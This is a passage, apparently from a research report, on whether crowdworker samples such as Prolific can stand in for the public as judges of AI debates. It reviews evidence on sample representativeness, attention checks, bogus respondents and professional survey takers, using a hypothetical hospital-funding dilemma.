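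The opt-in samples were off by 5.8 percentage points on average and the probability-based panels by 2.6. The three probability-based panels ranged from 2.3 to 3.0 points, while the best opt-in sample was off by 5.0. All three opt-in samples had quotas on age by gender, race and ethnicity, and education, and Pew weighted all six samples the same way. The opt-in samples were therefore about twice as far off even with the education quota that Prolific's ready-made samples lack.

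The opt-in samples had larger errors within some groups, averaging 11.2 points among adults under 30 and 10.8 among Hispanic adults, compared with 3.6 points for each group on the probability-based panels. As in the hospital example, the samples had the right number of young people, but their answers differed from those of young people in general. Pew attributes much of the error to careless or dishonest respondents who said yes to nearly everything.

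Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* found that errors varied widely by question. The opt-in samples overstated the share of adults receiving food stamps by 16 points, but all six samples came close on how people had voted in 2020. The probability-based panels also made a serious error, overstating turnout in that election by 8 or 9 points. People who agree to join a panel, even after a random invitation, are evidently more civically engaged than average. Climate Assembly UK had similar problems with recruitment.

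The study provides limited evidence about judges on Prolific. Pew didn't disclose the providers' names, so nobody can tell whether Prolific resembles any of them. The benchmarks are also mostly facts about people's lives, because governments don't publish figures on moral opinions, such as the share of the public who would rather extend a child's life than relieve a thousand people's pain. Past votes are the closest benchmark to an opinion, and the opt-in samples did well on those.

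Newer evidence doesn't overturn the ranking, but it makes random invitation look less reliable. Ipsos (2026) cites an average gap of 3.3 points between its probability-based panel and outside benchmarks, close to Pew's figure. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (2025) compared 34 German surveys with the actual Covid-19 vaccination rate among people aged 18 to 59 and found a median error of 9.8 points, with most surveys too high. Because that median covers all the surveys together, it is little evidence about opt-in samples in particular, but it shows that many surveys can be badly wrong about the same figure. Verasight, a survey company with an interest in the matter, cites an analysis of 355 polls from the last two months of the 2020 American campaign. The 81 polls with probability samples had an average error of 6 per cent, larger than that of the opt-in polls, and all 81 overestimated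 Joe Biden's support.

### The AIMS comparison

*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* tests Prolific's representative sample on questions of value. It uses the November and December 2024 round of the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which asks Americans how they regard AI systems and what they think people owe these systems. That round surveyed 1,099 adults recruited through the polling company Ipsos and 1,510 recruited through Prolific with the representative option switched on.

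| | Ipsos | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 51% | 50% |
| Aged 55 and over | 39% | 36.5% |
| Hispanic | 17.7% | 8% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 38.7% | 51.4% |
| Did not finish high school | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| Politics (1 = very liberal, 5 = very conservative) | 3.14 | 2.83 |
| No religion, agnostic or atheist | 22% | 36% |
| Has had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Works with AI | 19% | 31% |
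| Moral concern for AI (average score) | 2.94 | 2.51 |
| Perceived threat from AI (average score) | 4.72 | 4.47 |
| Supports a ban on developing sentient AI | 66% | 57% |

The Prolific and Ipsos samples matched on age and sex, and fairly well on region, as expected from the quotas and a broad pool. Prolific's match on ethnicity was only approximate. The samples differed on the traits that Prolific did not balance. Prolific's participants had more education, leaned further to the left, and had far more experience with AI. Only 16 per cent of them reported no experience of robots or AI, against 48 per cent of the Ipsos sample.

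Their views also showed statistically significant differences on 82 per cent of the questions after the researchers weighted both samples to the census. In samples this large, even small differences can be significant, so their size matters more than their number. The 9-point gap on banning sentient AI would be serious in any close verdict. The Prolific participants, who knew AI better, showed less moral concern for it and saw less danger in it.

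The researchers calculated how much of each gap between the Prolific and Ipsos samples could be accounted for by differences in age, sex, income, politics and contact with AI. For moral concern, these differences accounted for 4.3 per cent of the gap. For perceived threat the figure was minus 40 per cent, which means the model implies a larger gap, about 0.35 instead of the observed 0.25, if the two samples had been alike in these traits. The researchers conclude that it would be hard to turn Prolific data into something like the Ipsos results by adjusting for such traits. This looks like the right-hand column of the table in the hospital example.

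Weighting on education would also be problematic because only about 11 of the 1,510 people (0.7 per cent) had not finished high school. Each would have to count about 15 times to match the Ipsos figure, so the views of 11 people who happened to find a research platform would represent those of tens of millions.

The Ipsos sample is an imperfect benchmark, however. It came from several commercial panels that people sign up to, with quotas on education, income and region as well as age, sex and ethnicity. It is still an opt-in sample, though a better-balanced one, and some of the gap may come from its own errors. In the Ipsos sample, 17 per cent said that sentient AIs already exist, against 11 per cent on Prolific, and some of that 17 per cent may have been people who say yes to everything. *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples*, a larger comparison with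 13,053 participants, gives this suspicion some support. It found that samples with demographic quotas resembled the population better, including in their attitudes, but that their respondents often answered less carefully. The AIMS result therefore shows that two samples can match on age and sex and still differ by 9 points on a question of value, but it doesn't show which was closer to the public.

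### Levels and differences

Researchers who work with opt-in samples can fairly reply that they are often not trying to estimate what share of the public holds a view. Instead, they run experiments in which they randomly split participants into two groups, show each group something different, and compare the answers. Even if a biased sample gives the wrong share of people who agree in each group, it can still give the right difference between the groups.

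Suppose the public would judge a factual question correctly 72 per cent of the time after an AI debate and 66 per cent of the time after consultancy, where one system argues alone. Suppose also that crowdworkers read more carefully and score 80 and 74 per cent. Their scores overstate the public's accuracy by 8 points in both conditions, but the advantage of debate is still 6 points because the equal biases cancel when one score is subtracted from the other.

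The evidence that this happens in practice is fairly strong. *The Generalizability of Survey Experiments* (Mullinix, Leeper and colleagues, 2015) reports three experiments run in late 2012 on a national sample from a probability-based panel and on four convenience samples: workers on Mechanical Turk, university staff, students, and voters leaving polling stations. In one experiment, some participants read only how much student debt Americans owed, while others read an argument that repaying a loan is the borrower's responsibility. All then rated a proposal to forgive the debt. The argument shifted opinion in the same direction in all five samples, and its effect in each convenience sample was statistically indistinguishable from its effect in the national sample.

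The second experiment asked whether a city should allow a hate group's rally. An argument about free speech made people more tolerant in four of the samples, but not in the sample of voters at polling stations. Those voters were already so tolerant without the argument that it could do little to increase their tolerance. In another 20 experiments, Mullinix and colleagues compared Mechanical Turk with a population-based sample and found "considerable similarity between many treatment effects".

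Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, repeated 27 survey experiments on online convenience samples, with 101,745 responses in all, and found results very close to the original national ones. They suggest this is partly because the treatments, with some exceptions, affected different kinds of people by about the same amount, so it mattered little who was in the sample.

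If debate helps some groups more than others, an unrepresentative sample can misestimate the gain from debate, just as it can misestimate the level of accuracy. Suppose debate, compared with consultancy, raises graduates' accuracy by 12 points and everyone else's by 2. The average gain is 8.5 points in a sample with 65 per cent graduates, but 6 points in a public with 40 per cent. If non-graduates instead find the long exchange hard to follow and do 10 points worse with debate, the sample shows a gain of 4.3 points, while the public would do 1.2 points worse. A researcher would conclude from the sample that debate beats consultancy, which would be false for the public. Weighting on education would correct both estimates, but only if the sample's non-graduates respond as non-graduates in the public do.

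There is some evidence that opt-in samples can distort differences between groups and relationships between answers. *Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples* reports that a well-known experiment on whether people prefer spending on "the poor" to spending on "welfare" gave the usual average result in all nine samples, but the effect's variation by party, race and age appeared only in the more representative ones. Weights restored the average effect but not this variation. Langer Research (2026), an American polling firm, lists several studies in which relationships between answers differed between opt-in and probability samples, and cites new work that found weaker question-wording effects in probability panels. Mullinix and colleagues themselves recommend population samples for testing whether an effect differs between groups.

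It is uncertain how far this reassurance extends to AI debates. The framing experiments gave people a short argument on one side and asked for an immediate opinion, which is closer to consultancy than to debate. Following an exchange over several turns and noticing which point went unanswered takes practice in reading difficult text. Prolific's participants probably have more of that practice than most people, so they may well gain more from debate than the public would. A careful researcher would report the gain separately for people with and without a degree, and trust the overall figure more if the two gains were similar.

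On a factual question, "debate beats consultancy" is a claim about the difference between two methods, and crowdworkers are a reasonable first choice for testing it. Some claims about contested values are also about differences. If 62 per cent of judges choose the hip operations after hearing only the case for them, and 40 per cent do after hearing only the case for the drug, consultancy has swung the judges by 22 points. The swing may well be similar among the public, even if both percentages would be different.

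A debate's verdict is the share of judges who take one side, such as 54 per cent for the hip patients. No second group's result is subtracted from that share, so any bias in the pool of judges remains in it. Whether the bias changes the winner depends on the margin. In the AIMS survey, both samples had a majority for banning sentient AI, although they differed by 9 points. In the hospital example, a sample only 5 points off gave the £10 million to the hip patients, when the public would have given it to the children.

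## Screening for attention and honesty

Quotas and weights can correct the mix of judges, but they don't screen out verdicts from people who picked a side without reading the debate.

### What careless verdicts do to the result

The harm careless judges do depends on how they choose. Suppose 60 per cent of attentive judges side with the hip operations, and 20 per cent of the sample picks a side at random. The random pickers split evenly on average, so the recorded share is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 58 per cent. Random answers pull any share towards 50 per cent, which on average preserves a majority but makes it harder to detect. Here the lead over 50 shrinks from 10 points to 8, so the researcher needs about 1.6 times as many judges to distinguish it from a tie with the same reliability. Differences between methods shrink too. If debate beats consultancy by 6 points among attentive judges, and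 a fifth of the judges in each group guess, the measured difference will average 4.8 points.

Judges who always click in the same place distort the result more. Suppose 46 per cent of attentive judges prefer the drug, and 10 per cent of the sample always clicks the first option. If the drug is listed first, its share is 0.9 × 46 + 10 = 51.4 per cent, and it wins a vote it should have lost. If it is listed second, its share is 41.4 per cent. A researcher who shows each order to half the judges gets the average, 46.4 per cent. The clickers' votes then split evenly between the two sides, as random votes would, and move the result only slightly towards 50 per cent.

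This works only if the order varies from judge to judge. If a researcher randomises the order once for the whole study, the result is either 51.4 or 41.4, and both are wrong. Randomising separately for each judge may not split the clickers exactly in half, but with 50 of them among 500 judges the error is usually under a percentage point. The order of the speakers needs randomising as well as the order of the buttons, since a judge who reads only the last statement may favour whoever made it.

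Order effects of this size occur in real surveys. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, analysed a Pew survey of 11,114 American adults from an opt-in marketplace. In that survey, 43 per cent said undocumented immigrants should not be allowed to stay legally when that answer came first, compared with 34 per cent when it came second. The same gap would appear if 9 per cent of respondents always clicked the first option and the order did not affect anyone else. Across 13 questions, the average gap was 7 points.

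Randomising the order of the answers does not correct for careless people who are drawn to a particular answer. In the same survey, respondents who gave irrelevant or nonsensical written answers reported voting for Donald Trump over Kamala Harris by a margin of 29 points, although the order of the candidates was random. In an earlier Pew study, respondents who said yes to nearly everything claimed to have voted for Joe Biden by even larger margins. Mercer suggests that many of them name whoever won. Others approve of whatever the survey mentions. A researcher should therefore avoid asking judges "Should the authority buy the drug?", because anyone who habitually says yes would be counted as favouring the drug. Asking judges to choose between the drug and the hip operations avoids this.

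### What each kind of check catches

| Check | Version for the hospital debate | Whom it catches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed response | "Choose 'strongly agree' on this line" | People who click without reading the line | People who read short instructions and skip long arguments |
| Comprehension | "Explain in your own words what you have to decide" | People who misunderstood the task | People who understood the task, then skimmed the debate |
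| Recall | "Which children gained two years of life?" | People who missed the correction about the trial | Lucky guessers |
| Consistency | The same verdict question again, a few minutes later | People who answer at random | People who always choose the same side without reading |
| Speed | Time spent on the transcript | People who could not have read it | People who left the page open and did something else |

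The instructed response is the easiest of these checks to write, but it is a poor guide to honesty. Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, counted people as bogus if they took the survey more than once, reported living outside the United States, repeatedly gave written answers that did not fit the question, or approved of everything. Of these people, 84 per cent chose "Silver" when a question told them to do so if they were paying attention, and 87 per cent passed a check for answering too fast. One language model did better still, passing 99.8 per cent of the usual checks, according to Mint's *AIs could turn opinion polls into gibberish*.

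A speed check can set a minimum reading time. A 1,500-word debate takes six minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so a judge who votes after ninety seconds hasn't read it, though taking fifteen minutes doesn't prove that a judge has. Consistency checks need care because debate is supposed to change minds, and a judge who switches sides after reading may have been paying close attention. A change of verdict suggests carelessness only if the judge gave both verdicts after reading and saw nothing new in between.

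A recall question about a point in the middle of the exchange comes closest to testing whether crowdworkers followed the debate. They should not be able to infer the answer from the opening statements, and the question should have enough answer options that guessing seldom succeeds.

### How the platforms compare

Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, compared five sources of participants and received no funding from any of them. They gave the same eight-minute survey to about 500 Americans each from Mechanical Turk, Prolific and CloudResearch, 575 from Qualtrics, and 555 psychology students. CloudResearch sells recruitment and screening tools, and its participants in this study were Mechanical Turk workers who had passed its filters. Qualtrics, a survey company, gets its participants from other suppliers. On Prolific, Mechanical Turk and CloudResearch,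 the researchers admitted only people who had completed at least 100 surveys and had an approval rating of at least 95 per cent.

The survey contained five attention checks, including an instruction to choose "strongly agree" and a question about a colour mentioned in the consent form. To count as high-quality, a respondent had to pass at least four. They also had to have a unique account, IP address and location, spend at least three minutes on the survey, leave no meaningless written comment, and not admit that their own data were poor. Midway through, everyone watched a 75-second video and later had to choose the correct description of it from three options.

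| Source | High-quality respondents | Recognised the video | Cost per high-quality respondent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 67.9% | 83.5% | $1.90 |
| CloudResearch | 62.0% | 81.8% | $2.00 |
| Qualtrics | 53.2% | 75.0% | $8.17 |
| Students | 52.8% | 73.0% | $0 (course credit) |
| Mechanical Turk | 26.4% | 52.2% | $4.36 |

Prolific's 67.9 per cent probably understates the quality of its participants. At least 98 per cent of them passed each of the five attention checks. Most of the losses came from the other conditions: 14 per cent admitted to poor data, 10 per cent finished too fast, and 10 per cent shared a location with someone else, which honest people can do.

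The video result is more worrying for a debate. The video lasted little more than a minute, and someone who had forgotten it could still pick the right description a third of the time by guessing. If everyone who had forgotten it guessed, only about 75 per cent of the Prolific sample and 28 per cent of the Mechanical Turk sample remembered it. A group of judges can therefore pass simple checks almost perfectly while a quarter of them have lost track of the content.

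Much of the other evidence comes from companies that sell access to participants. *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research* (2021), co-written by Prolific's chief executive, compared Prolific with Mechanical Turk, CloudResearch, Qualtrics and the panel company Dynata. One of its checks was an instruction, hidden at the end of a dull paragraph, to choose particular numbers on the next two questions. Gordon (2021), summarising the work for Prolific, reports that 69 per cent of Prolific's participants passed both this and a simpler check, compared with about half on Mechanical Turk and 22 per cent at Qualtrics and Dynata. These pass rates are far below those in the survey by Douglas and colleagues, probably in part because the hidden instruction was harder to spot. Debate judges have a similar task when they look for an unanswered point in a long exchange.

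CloudResearch disputed the comparison. In *Comparing Data Quality on CloudResearch to Prolific*, Litman, Moss and colleagues pointed out that the researchers had switched off CloudResearch's quality filters without saying so in the preprint. They also objected that Prolific's participants had apparently received £1.50 each, then worth about $1.92, while the others received $1.50. CloudResearch repeated the study with its own approved participants and reported better data than Prolific's. The published version of the Prolific paper added a second study with the filters on, which found the two companies about equal. OConnel and colleagues (2025) note that Prolific funded research favouring Prolific, and that CloudResearch sponsored the reply favouring CloudResearch. The independent survey, which also put the two close together, is better evidence that they are similar.

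Newer comparisons still favour Prolific. In *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research*, Prolific participants passed an average of 2.79 out of three attention checks, compared with 2.52 on Pollfish (a mobile survey service), 2.36 on Qualtrics and 2.28 on Mechanical Turk. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran one survey with 50 people on Prolific and 49 on Mechanical Turk, all with approval ratings above 98 per cent. It flagged 8 per cent of the Prolific group and 83.7 per cent of the Mechanical Turk group for using a language model. It also found closely related internet addresses among 40.8 per cent of the Mechanical Turk group and none of the Prolific group.

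Because Mechanical Turk has closed, its poor scores matter mainly to readers of older studies. The CloudResearch tool that Douglas and colleagues tested scored well, but it recruited from the same marketplace, so researchers presumably can no longer buy it.

Tang and colleagues advise against using any attention checks on Prolific. They compared Prolific participants' answers about privacy and security with those from a Pew probability sample, and found that checks made the survey longer without bringing the answers closer to the public's. Their survey took about six minutes and asked short questions that people could answer from their own experience or knowledge. The advice probably doesn't apply to judging debates, because a judge who hasn't read the debate has no such knowledge to answer from.

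### False answers to qualify

The health authority might want to reserve some places for people waiting for a hip replacement. Once a study announces this, others have a reason to lie about waiting for one. In the second Prolific study, researchers mentioned a very well-paid follow-up and asked participants whether they met its criteria. The researchers had adjusted the criteria for each person so that nobody did. According to Gordon, 48 per cent of participants on Prolific claimed to qualify, compared with 55 per cent on CloudResearch and 60 per cent on Mechanical Turk. These figures probably exaggerate the rate of lying in an ordinary study, because the reward was unusually tempting.

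Even a low rate of lying can leave impostors outnumbering the real members of a rare group. Suppose that 1 per cent of a pool of 10,000 people are waiting for a new hip, and that 5 per cent of the rest falsely say they are. That gives 100 real patients and 495 impostors, so 83 per cent of the people who say they are waiting are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Pluses and Pitfalls of Online Research* describes a Vanderbilt University team that tried to recruit twins online and discovered that most of the pairs were not twins.

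Researchers can reduce the temptation to lie to get into a study by screening participants on answers they gave the platform before the study existed. They can then ask again within the study without revealing which answer qualifies. For example, a study of people who have had a hip replacement could list that operation among a dozen others. Someone who lied when joining the platform and repeats the lie can still pass both checks.

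The Pew survey analysed by Mercer asked respondents about things that almost nobody could truthfully claim. Six per cent of respondents said they used Fizzypress, a social network that Pew had invented, and 10 per cent said they had visited the International Space Station. Eighteen per cent said yes to at least one of four such questions. Removing these respondents cut the average order effect from 7 points to 3.

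Bogus answers can seriously distort results on questions where the true share is small. In an opt-in poll, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3 per cent when Pew asked a probability sample, according to Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud*. Bogus answers can't distort a verdict near 50 per cent as much, but even a small error could change the winner.

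Kennedy and colleagues found that 4 to 7 per cent of respondents in their four opt-in samples were bogus, compared with 1 per cent in two panels recruited by post from random addresses. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026) attributes the difference to scale. One person can open several accounts on an opt-in site and complete hundreds of surveys a day, whereas members of Pew's panel cannot enrol themselves, have one account each and take fewer than two surveys a month on average. Large-scale fraud would also be difficult in a citizens' assembly, where the organiser writes to random addresses and meets the members in person. Prolific's identity checks offer some protection too, but neither Pew study shows how its rate of bogus respondents compares.

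### Twenty minutes or two weekends

A fixed fee rewards judges for rushing. If a twenty-minute debate study pays £3, a judge who takes the full time earns £9 an hour, and one who finishes in five minutes earns £36. Climate Assembly UK paid its members by the weekend, so they earned nothing extra by skimming. Higher pay may improve crowdworkers' answers, as it did in a Mechanical Turk study cited by Douglas and colleagues. But unless payment depends on reading the debate, higher pay also increases what judges gain by skipping it.

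The 40 residents in the hospital example would each spend 24 hours on the question, at six hours a day over two weekends. That is 72 times as long as a crowdworker who spends twenty minutes. The whole panel would put in 960 hours, compared with 167 for 500 crowdworkers. With the extra time, a resident who misses the correction about the trial may also hear it from someone else at the table, while a crowdworker who misses it would vote without knowing about it.

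Assembly members' attention is harder to measure than their attendance. Very few members of Climate Assembly UK dropped out over its six weekends, and bored or confused members would probably have left in larger numbers. But people can attend a lecture and take in very little, so an attendance rate isn't comparable to the share of crowdworkers who remember a video. Organisers could compare the two groups fairly by asking both the same recall questions. The assembly members would very likely do better, though part of their lead would reflect the kind of person who volunteers for six weekends.

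### Whom the checks remove

People who fail checks differ demographically from people who pass. In Mercer's survey, the trap questions flagged Hispanic respondents 22 percentage points more often than white respondents and men 9 points more often than women. They also flagged young adults especially often. Compared with people with some college education, college graduates failed 11 points more often, and people with no more than a high school education failed 7 points more often. Sentry, a prescreening tool made by CloudResearch, which also supplied the sample, would have removed nearly half of all respondents. It flagged people with a high school education or less 13 points more often than college graduates.

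Mercer warns against concluding that young or Hispanic people answer badly, because many bogus respondents probably lie about belonging to these groups. Removing these impostors does not reduce the groups' representation, but screening does harm if it also removes real people. Pew also tried keeping only respondents whose names and addresses matched a register of voters, which discarded 64 per cent of the sample and made the data worse, because many honest people had declined to give their details. Only 3 per cent of those who declined had said yes to nearly everything, compared with 12 per cent of those who agreed.

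Even accurate screening can move a result away from the truth. Before any screening, the survey showed Trump and Harris tied at 48 per cent, although Trump had won by about 2 points. Removing people who failed the trap questions put Harris 3 points ahead, and the Sentry checks put her 6 ahead. The genuine respondents leaned towards Harris, but bogus claims to have voted for Trump had hidden this. Researchers who screen out careless judges should therefore expect any bias in who joined to become more visible, and should recalculate the weights afterwards.

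Comprehension checks also remove sincere people who find a long text difficult, which can skew the result. Suppose a sample matches the public exactly and contains 200 graduates, 60 per cent of whom favour the hips, and 300 non-graduates, 40 per cent of whom do. The true share is 48 per cent. If 90 per cent of the graduates and 60 per cent of the non-graduates pass the check, 180 of each remain and the vote is tied. Weighting by education restores the 48 per cent, provided that the non-graduates who failed would have voted like those who passed.

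Whether to drop these judges depends on the authority's purpose. People who read sincerely but poorly belong in an estimate of the region's verdict, but not in an estimate of what competent readers would decide. Impostors and people who never opened the debate belong in neither. The shares with and without the people who failed the recall question are worth publishing together.

Approval ratings raise the same difficulty before a study starts. Kennedy and colleagues doubt that a sample limited to workers with a 95 per cent rating can represent Americans of all abilities. The ratings are also a weak filter. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* explains that academic researchers on Mechanical Turk usually have to pay everyone who finishes, so careless workers may rarely be rejected.

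Researchers comparing debate with consultancy need to screen judges before splitting them into groups. Suppose half the judges read well and are right 80 per cent of the time, and the other half read poorly and are right 60 per cent of the time, whichever method they see. Both methods then score 70 per cent. Now suppose the debate is long, so a recall question afterwards removes half the poor readers from the debate group but nobody from the consultancy group. The debate group's score rises to 73.3 per cent, and debate appears to help when it made no difference. A reading test given before the split would remove the same kinds of people from both groups.

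## Dealing with professional survey takers

Some of the judges who pass attention checks most easily have seen hundreds of them before. Members of a citizens' assembly are usually new to judging, whereas a judge on Prolific may take a dozen other studies in the same week. That practice could make someone better at reading arguments but less representative of the public.

### Who counts as a professional

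Professional survey takers complete many studies, usually for the money, but researchers disagree about how many studies make someone a professional. Hillygus, Jackson and Young (2014), in *Professional respondents in non-probability online panels*, found that earlier work set thresholds ranging from four surveys a month to 30. Other researchers use the number of panels a person belongs to, or how long they have belonged to one. Motive might be a better test, since one person may take a survey a day out of curiosity and another may do so to pay the rent. But motive is hard to measure, so most researchers rely on counts.

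People may understate how many surveys they take if they suspect that researchers disapprove. Clemm von Hohenberg, Ventura and colleagues (2024), in *Survey Professionalism*, avoided this problem by collecting the browsing histories of Americans in three samples from 2018 and 2019. They tried several cut-offs for counting someone as a professional, such as spending more than half of their browsing time on survey sites. Across these cut-offs, professionals made up 35 to 71 per cent of the sample from Lucid, a marketplace that gathers respondents from other suppliers, 8 to 17 per cent of the sample from YouGov's panel, and 2 to 12 per cent of people recruited through Facebook advertisements. These shares may be too high, because people who hand over their browsing history for a reward may also be keener than average on paid surveys.

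### How few people do most of the work

Frequent participants fill a disproportionate share of the places in studies. If 10 of every 100 people on a platform take 20 studies a week and the other 90 take one each, the 10 fill 200 of the 290 places, or 69 per cent. Real panels have been more lopsided. Hillygus and her co-authors cite a 2006 industry study in which fewer than 1 per cent of the members of ten large American panels completed 34 per cent of the questionnaires.

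*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) uses the Prolific records of 408 participants in the United States, Britain and Canada, who made 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. That is about 1,750 each, or at least ten a week on average even if all 408 were active for the whole period. The Gini coefficient was 0.575, which means that two of these participants picked at random differ by about 2,000 submissions on average. All 408 used ChatGPT weekly and had agreed to share personal data in two separate studies, so they are probably busier than most people on the platform.

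The same researchers also surveyed 2,500 Prolific participants in July 2026, with no quotas and no minimum approval rating. In all three countries, people with fewer than 100 approved submissions made up a smaller share of the sample than of the active pool. A debate study open to everyone will therefore tend to fill with experienced survey takers unless the researcher takes steps to prevent it.

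Few crowdworkers can be living on what they earn from surveys. Sacra, which publishes estimates about private companies, estimates that Prolific had more than 200,000 active participants in 2025, who spent over 8 million hours on the platform. That is about 40 hours each over the year, worth $320 at the platform's minimum of $8 an hour. A minority earn much more than this average. On Mechanical Turk, almost 14 per cent of workers in a 2010 survey cited by Hillygus and colleagues called it their main source of income. Pay there was also low, with 52 per cent of the workers surveyed by Pew Research Center (2016) reporting that they earned less than $5 an hour.

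Heavy participation also means that different researchers often recruit the same people. Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues (2015), in *The average laboratory samples a population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers*, estimated the size of the pool with a method that ecologists use to count fish. In one of their examples, two studies ran at the same time. About 9,950 workers took the first, 3,014 took the second, and 1,839 took both. Since 61 per cent of the workers in the second study had also taken the first, the first study had presumably reached about 61 per cent of all available workers, which makes the total about 9,950 ÷ 0.61, or 16,300. The estimate is too low if the same keen workers take every study, but the workers it then misses seldom take part.

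Using 114,460 sessions from seven laboratories, Stewart and his co-authors estimated that a typical laboratory could reach about 7,300 Mechanical Turk workers in any three months, while Amazon was advertising 500,000. Half of the workers left within about seven months, and 36 per cent took part in studies for more than one of the laboratories. Sehgal and colleagues counted 53,504 active people in Prolific's British pool. Even with this larger pool, a programme of ten debates with 500 new judges each would use up 9 per cent of it.

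### How frequent participants differ

Hillygus and colleagues studied 1,000 Americans from YouGov's panel who answered a long political survey around the 2010 congressional election. The results did not match their expectation that frequent participants would be careless.

| | Belonged to one panel | Belonged to three or more | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew which party controlled the House of Representatives | 91% | 74% | 38% |
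| Said they had voted in 2010 | 89% | 74% | 45.5% |

People who belonged to several survey panels knew less about politics and voted less often, which made them more like the public. They were also more moderate. Hillygus and her co-authors suspect that people who rarely take surveys join a political one because they like politics, while frequent participants join for the money and don't much care about the topic. A study advertised as being about hip replacements and sick children might likewise attract occasional participants with a personal stake in the topic, so excluding professionals would leave a higher proportion of such judges. However, this evidence comes from one political survey on one panel, and Clemm von Hohenberg and colleagues found no consistent political or demographic differences between professionals and others across their three samples.

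Both groups can still differ from people who never join. *The Daily Lives of Crowdsourced U.S. Respondents* (Rinderknecht, Doan and Sayer, 2025) compared time diaries from 156 Prolific participants with diaries from an official American survey. The Prolific participants spent more time at home, alone and at leisure, and less time on housework and caring for others. Adjusting for demographics did not remove the differences. People who do less caring may weigh the £10 million differently from people who spend their days looking after a child or a parent. Standard quotas do not account for time spent caring.

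The typical professional finished 7 to 19 per cent faster than the typical non-professional in the browsing study, but slightly slower in the 2010 election survey. In that survey, frequent participants also skipped more questions, said "don't know" more often and typed more junk into text boxes. Most of these differences disappeared once the researchers controlled for political knowledge, so many of the blanks may have come from people who had no answer to give.

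The browsing histories give more reason to doubt professionals' honesty. In the YouGov sample, 69 per cent of professionals had gone back to at least one questionnaire on another site after an hour or more, compared with 8 per cent of other respondents. Some were probably finishing what they had started, but others may have been trying to get paid twice. Prolific's identity check makes this harder.

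How well participants know standard experiments depends on the platform. Members of market-research panels take many surveys but rarely see the materials that psychologists use, according to *Online panels in social science research*, whereas Mechanical Turk workers often saw them. The best-known example is a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In *Conducting Online Behavioral Research Using Crowdsourcing Services in Japan*, 18.6 per cent of students had already taken the test that contains this puzzle, compared with 10.4 per cent of crowdworkers.

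### Selection, conditioning and learned strategy

*A critical review of studies investigating the quality of data* (Callegaro, Villar and colleagues, 2014) describes a 2008 study of 17 American panels. In that study, 50 per cent of people who had joined within the past three months would recommend a new soup, compared with 37 per cent of those who had belonged for three years or more. The gap has three possible explanations, and each calls for a different response from someone recruiting judges.

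Selection can make a panel less typical without changing anyone's opinions. On a panel that rates soup, people who are easily pleased may leave after a few months, so those who remain are harder to please. Among debate judges, people with free time and a tolerance for long texts would stay on the platform, while impatient people would leave. Practice would not have changed the judges who stayed, so a break from studies would not make them more typical.

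Conditioning occurs when answering questions changes a person's later answers. After three years of product surveys, people may have thought more about products such as soup than they otherwise would, and become harder to impress. A judge who has weighed many life-and-death dilemmas may likewise arrive at the hospital debate with settled views on whether the number of people saved matters more than their age. These views are sincere, but they come from practice that the public has not had.

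Learned strategy means knowing which answers save effort. Long-standing panel members may have noticed that an enthusiastic answer brings more questions. A debate judge might discover that choosing a side avoids the compulsory text box that opens after "undecided". Workers can also learn such strategies from each other. *Upon Repeated Reflection* cites a finding that 60 per cent of Mechanical Turk workers used discussion forums, and adds that solutions to the bat-and-ball puzzle are easy to find online. By contrast, when experimenters gave 62 people 50 variants of the puzzle in one sitting, only 10 improved.

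Prolific participants have little chance to learn from rejection, because researchers approved about 99.7 per cent of the submissions that Sehgal and colleagues analysed. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025), eight submissions failed at least one of two attention checks, but the researchers paid for all of them because Prolific allows rejection only if a participant fails both. A practised participant can reasonably conclude that passing one check is enough to get paid.

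### Meeting the same task twice

Chandler, Paolacci and colleagues (2015) directly tested the effect of prior exposure in *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes*. They asked people who had completed 12 tasks online for Many Labs, a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments, to do the same 12 again a few days, a week or a month later. Some people saw the same version of a task as before, and others saw the version a different group had seen the first time.

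The Association for Psychological Science's *Watch Out for the Experienced Study Participant* reports that the average effect fell from 0.82 to 0.63 when the same people took part a second time. Both figures are Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers. To detect an effect 23 per cent smaller, a researcher would need about 1.7 times as many people, because the required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. Selection can't easily explain the fall, since the participants were the same both times. The fall was largest among people who were given a different version the second time, though the researchers had no direct evidence of the cause.

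Switching versions would be especially harmful when comparing debate with consultancy. Someone who hears only the case for the drug in March and only the case for the hips in April has heard both sides by the second verdict, as in a debate. A 23 per cent reduction would shrink the 22-point swing between the two consultancies in the earlier example to 17 points, making consultancy look less dangerous than it is.

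Zwaan, Pecher and colleagues (2017), in *Participant Nonnaiveté and the reproducibility of cognitive psychology*, repeated nine experiments on perception, memory and language and found that the effects were no smaller among people who had done them before. Remembering such tasks probably gives people little they can use. A verdict on the £10 million is a considered opinion that a judge can revise, so it seems closer to the judgement tasks, where effects did shrink.

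Chandler's experiment tested people who saw the same task again within a month, so it provides no direct evidence about a judge who has taken 1,700 unrelated studies but never seen an AI debate. *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, a defence of the Mechanical Turk pool, points out that few studies have shown prior exposure changing behaviour there. Many of the survey experiments that Mullinix and colleagues repeated on the same platform produced normal effects despite its practised workers. A judge's general survey experience is therefore a smaller worry than having already seen a debate on the same question, including earlier in the same study.

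### What practice does to a verdict

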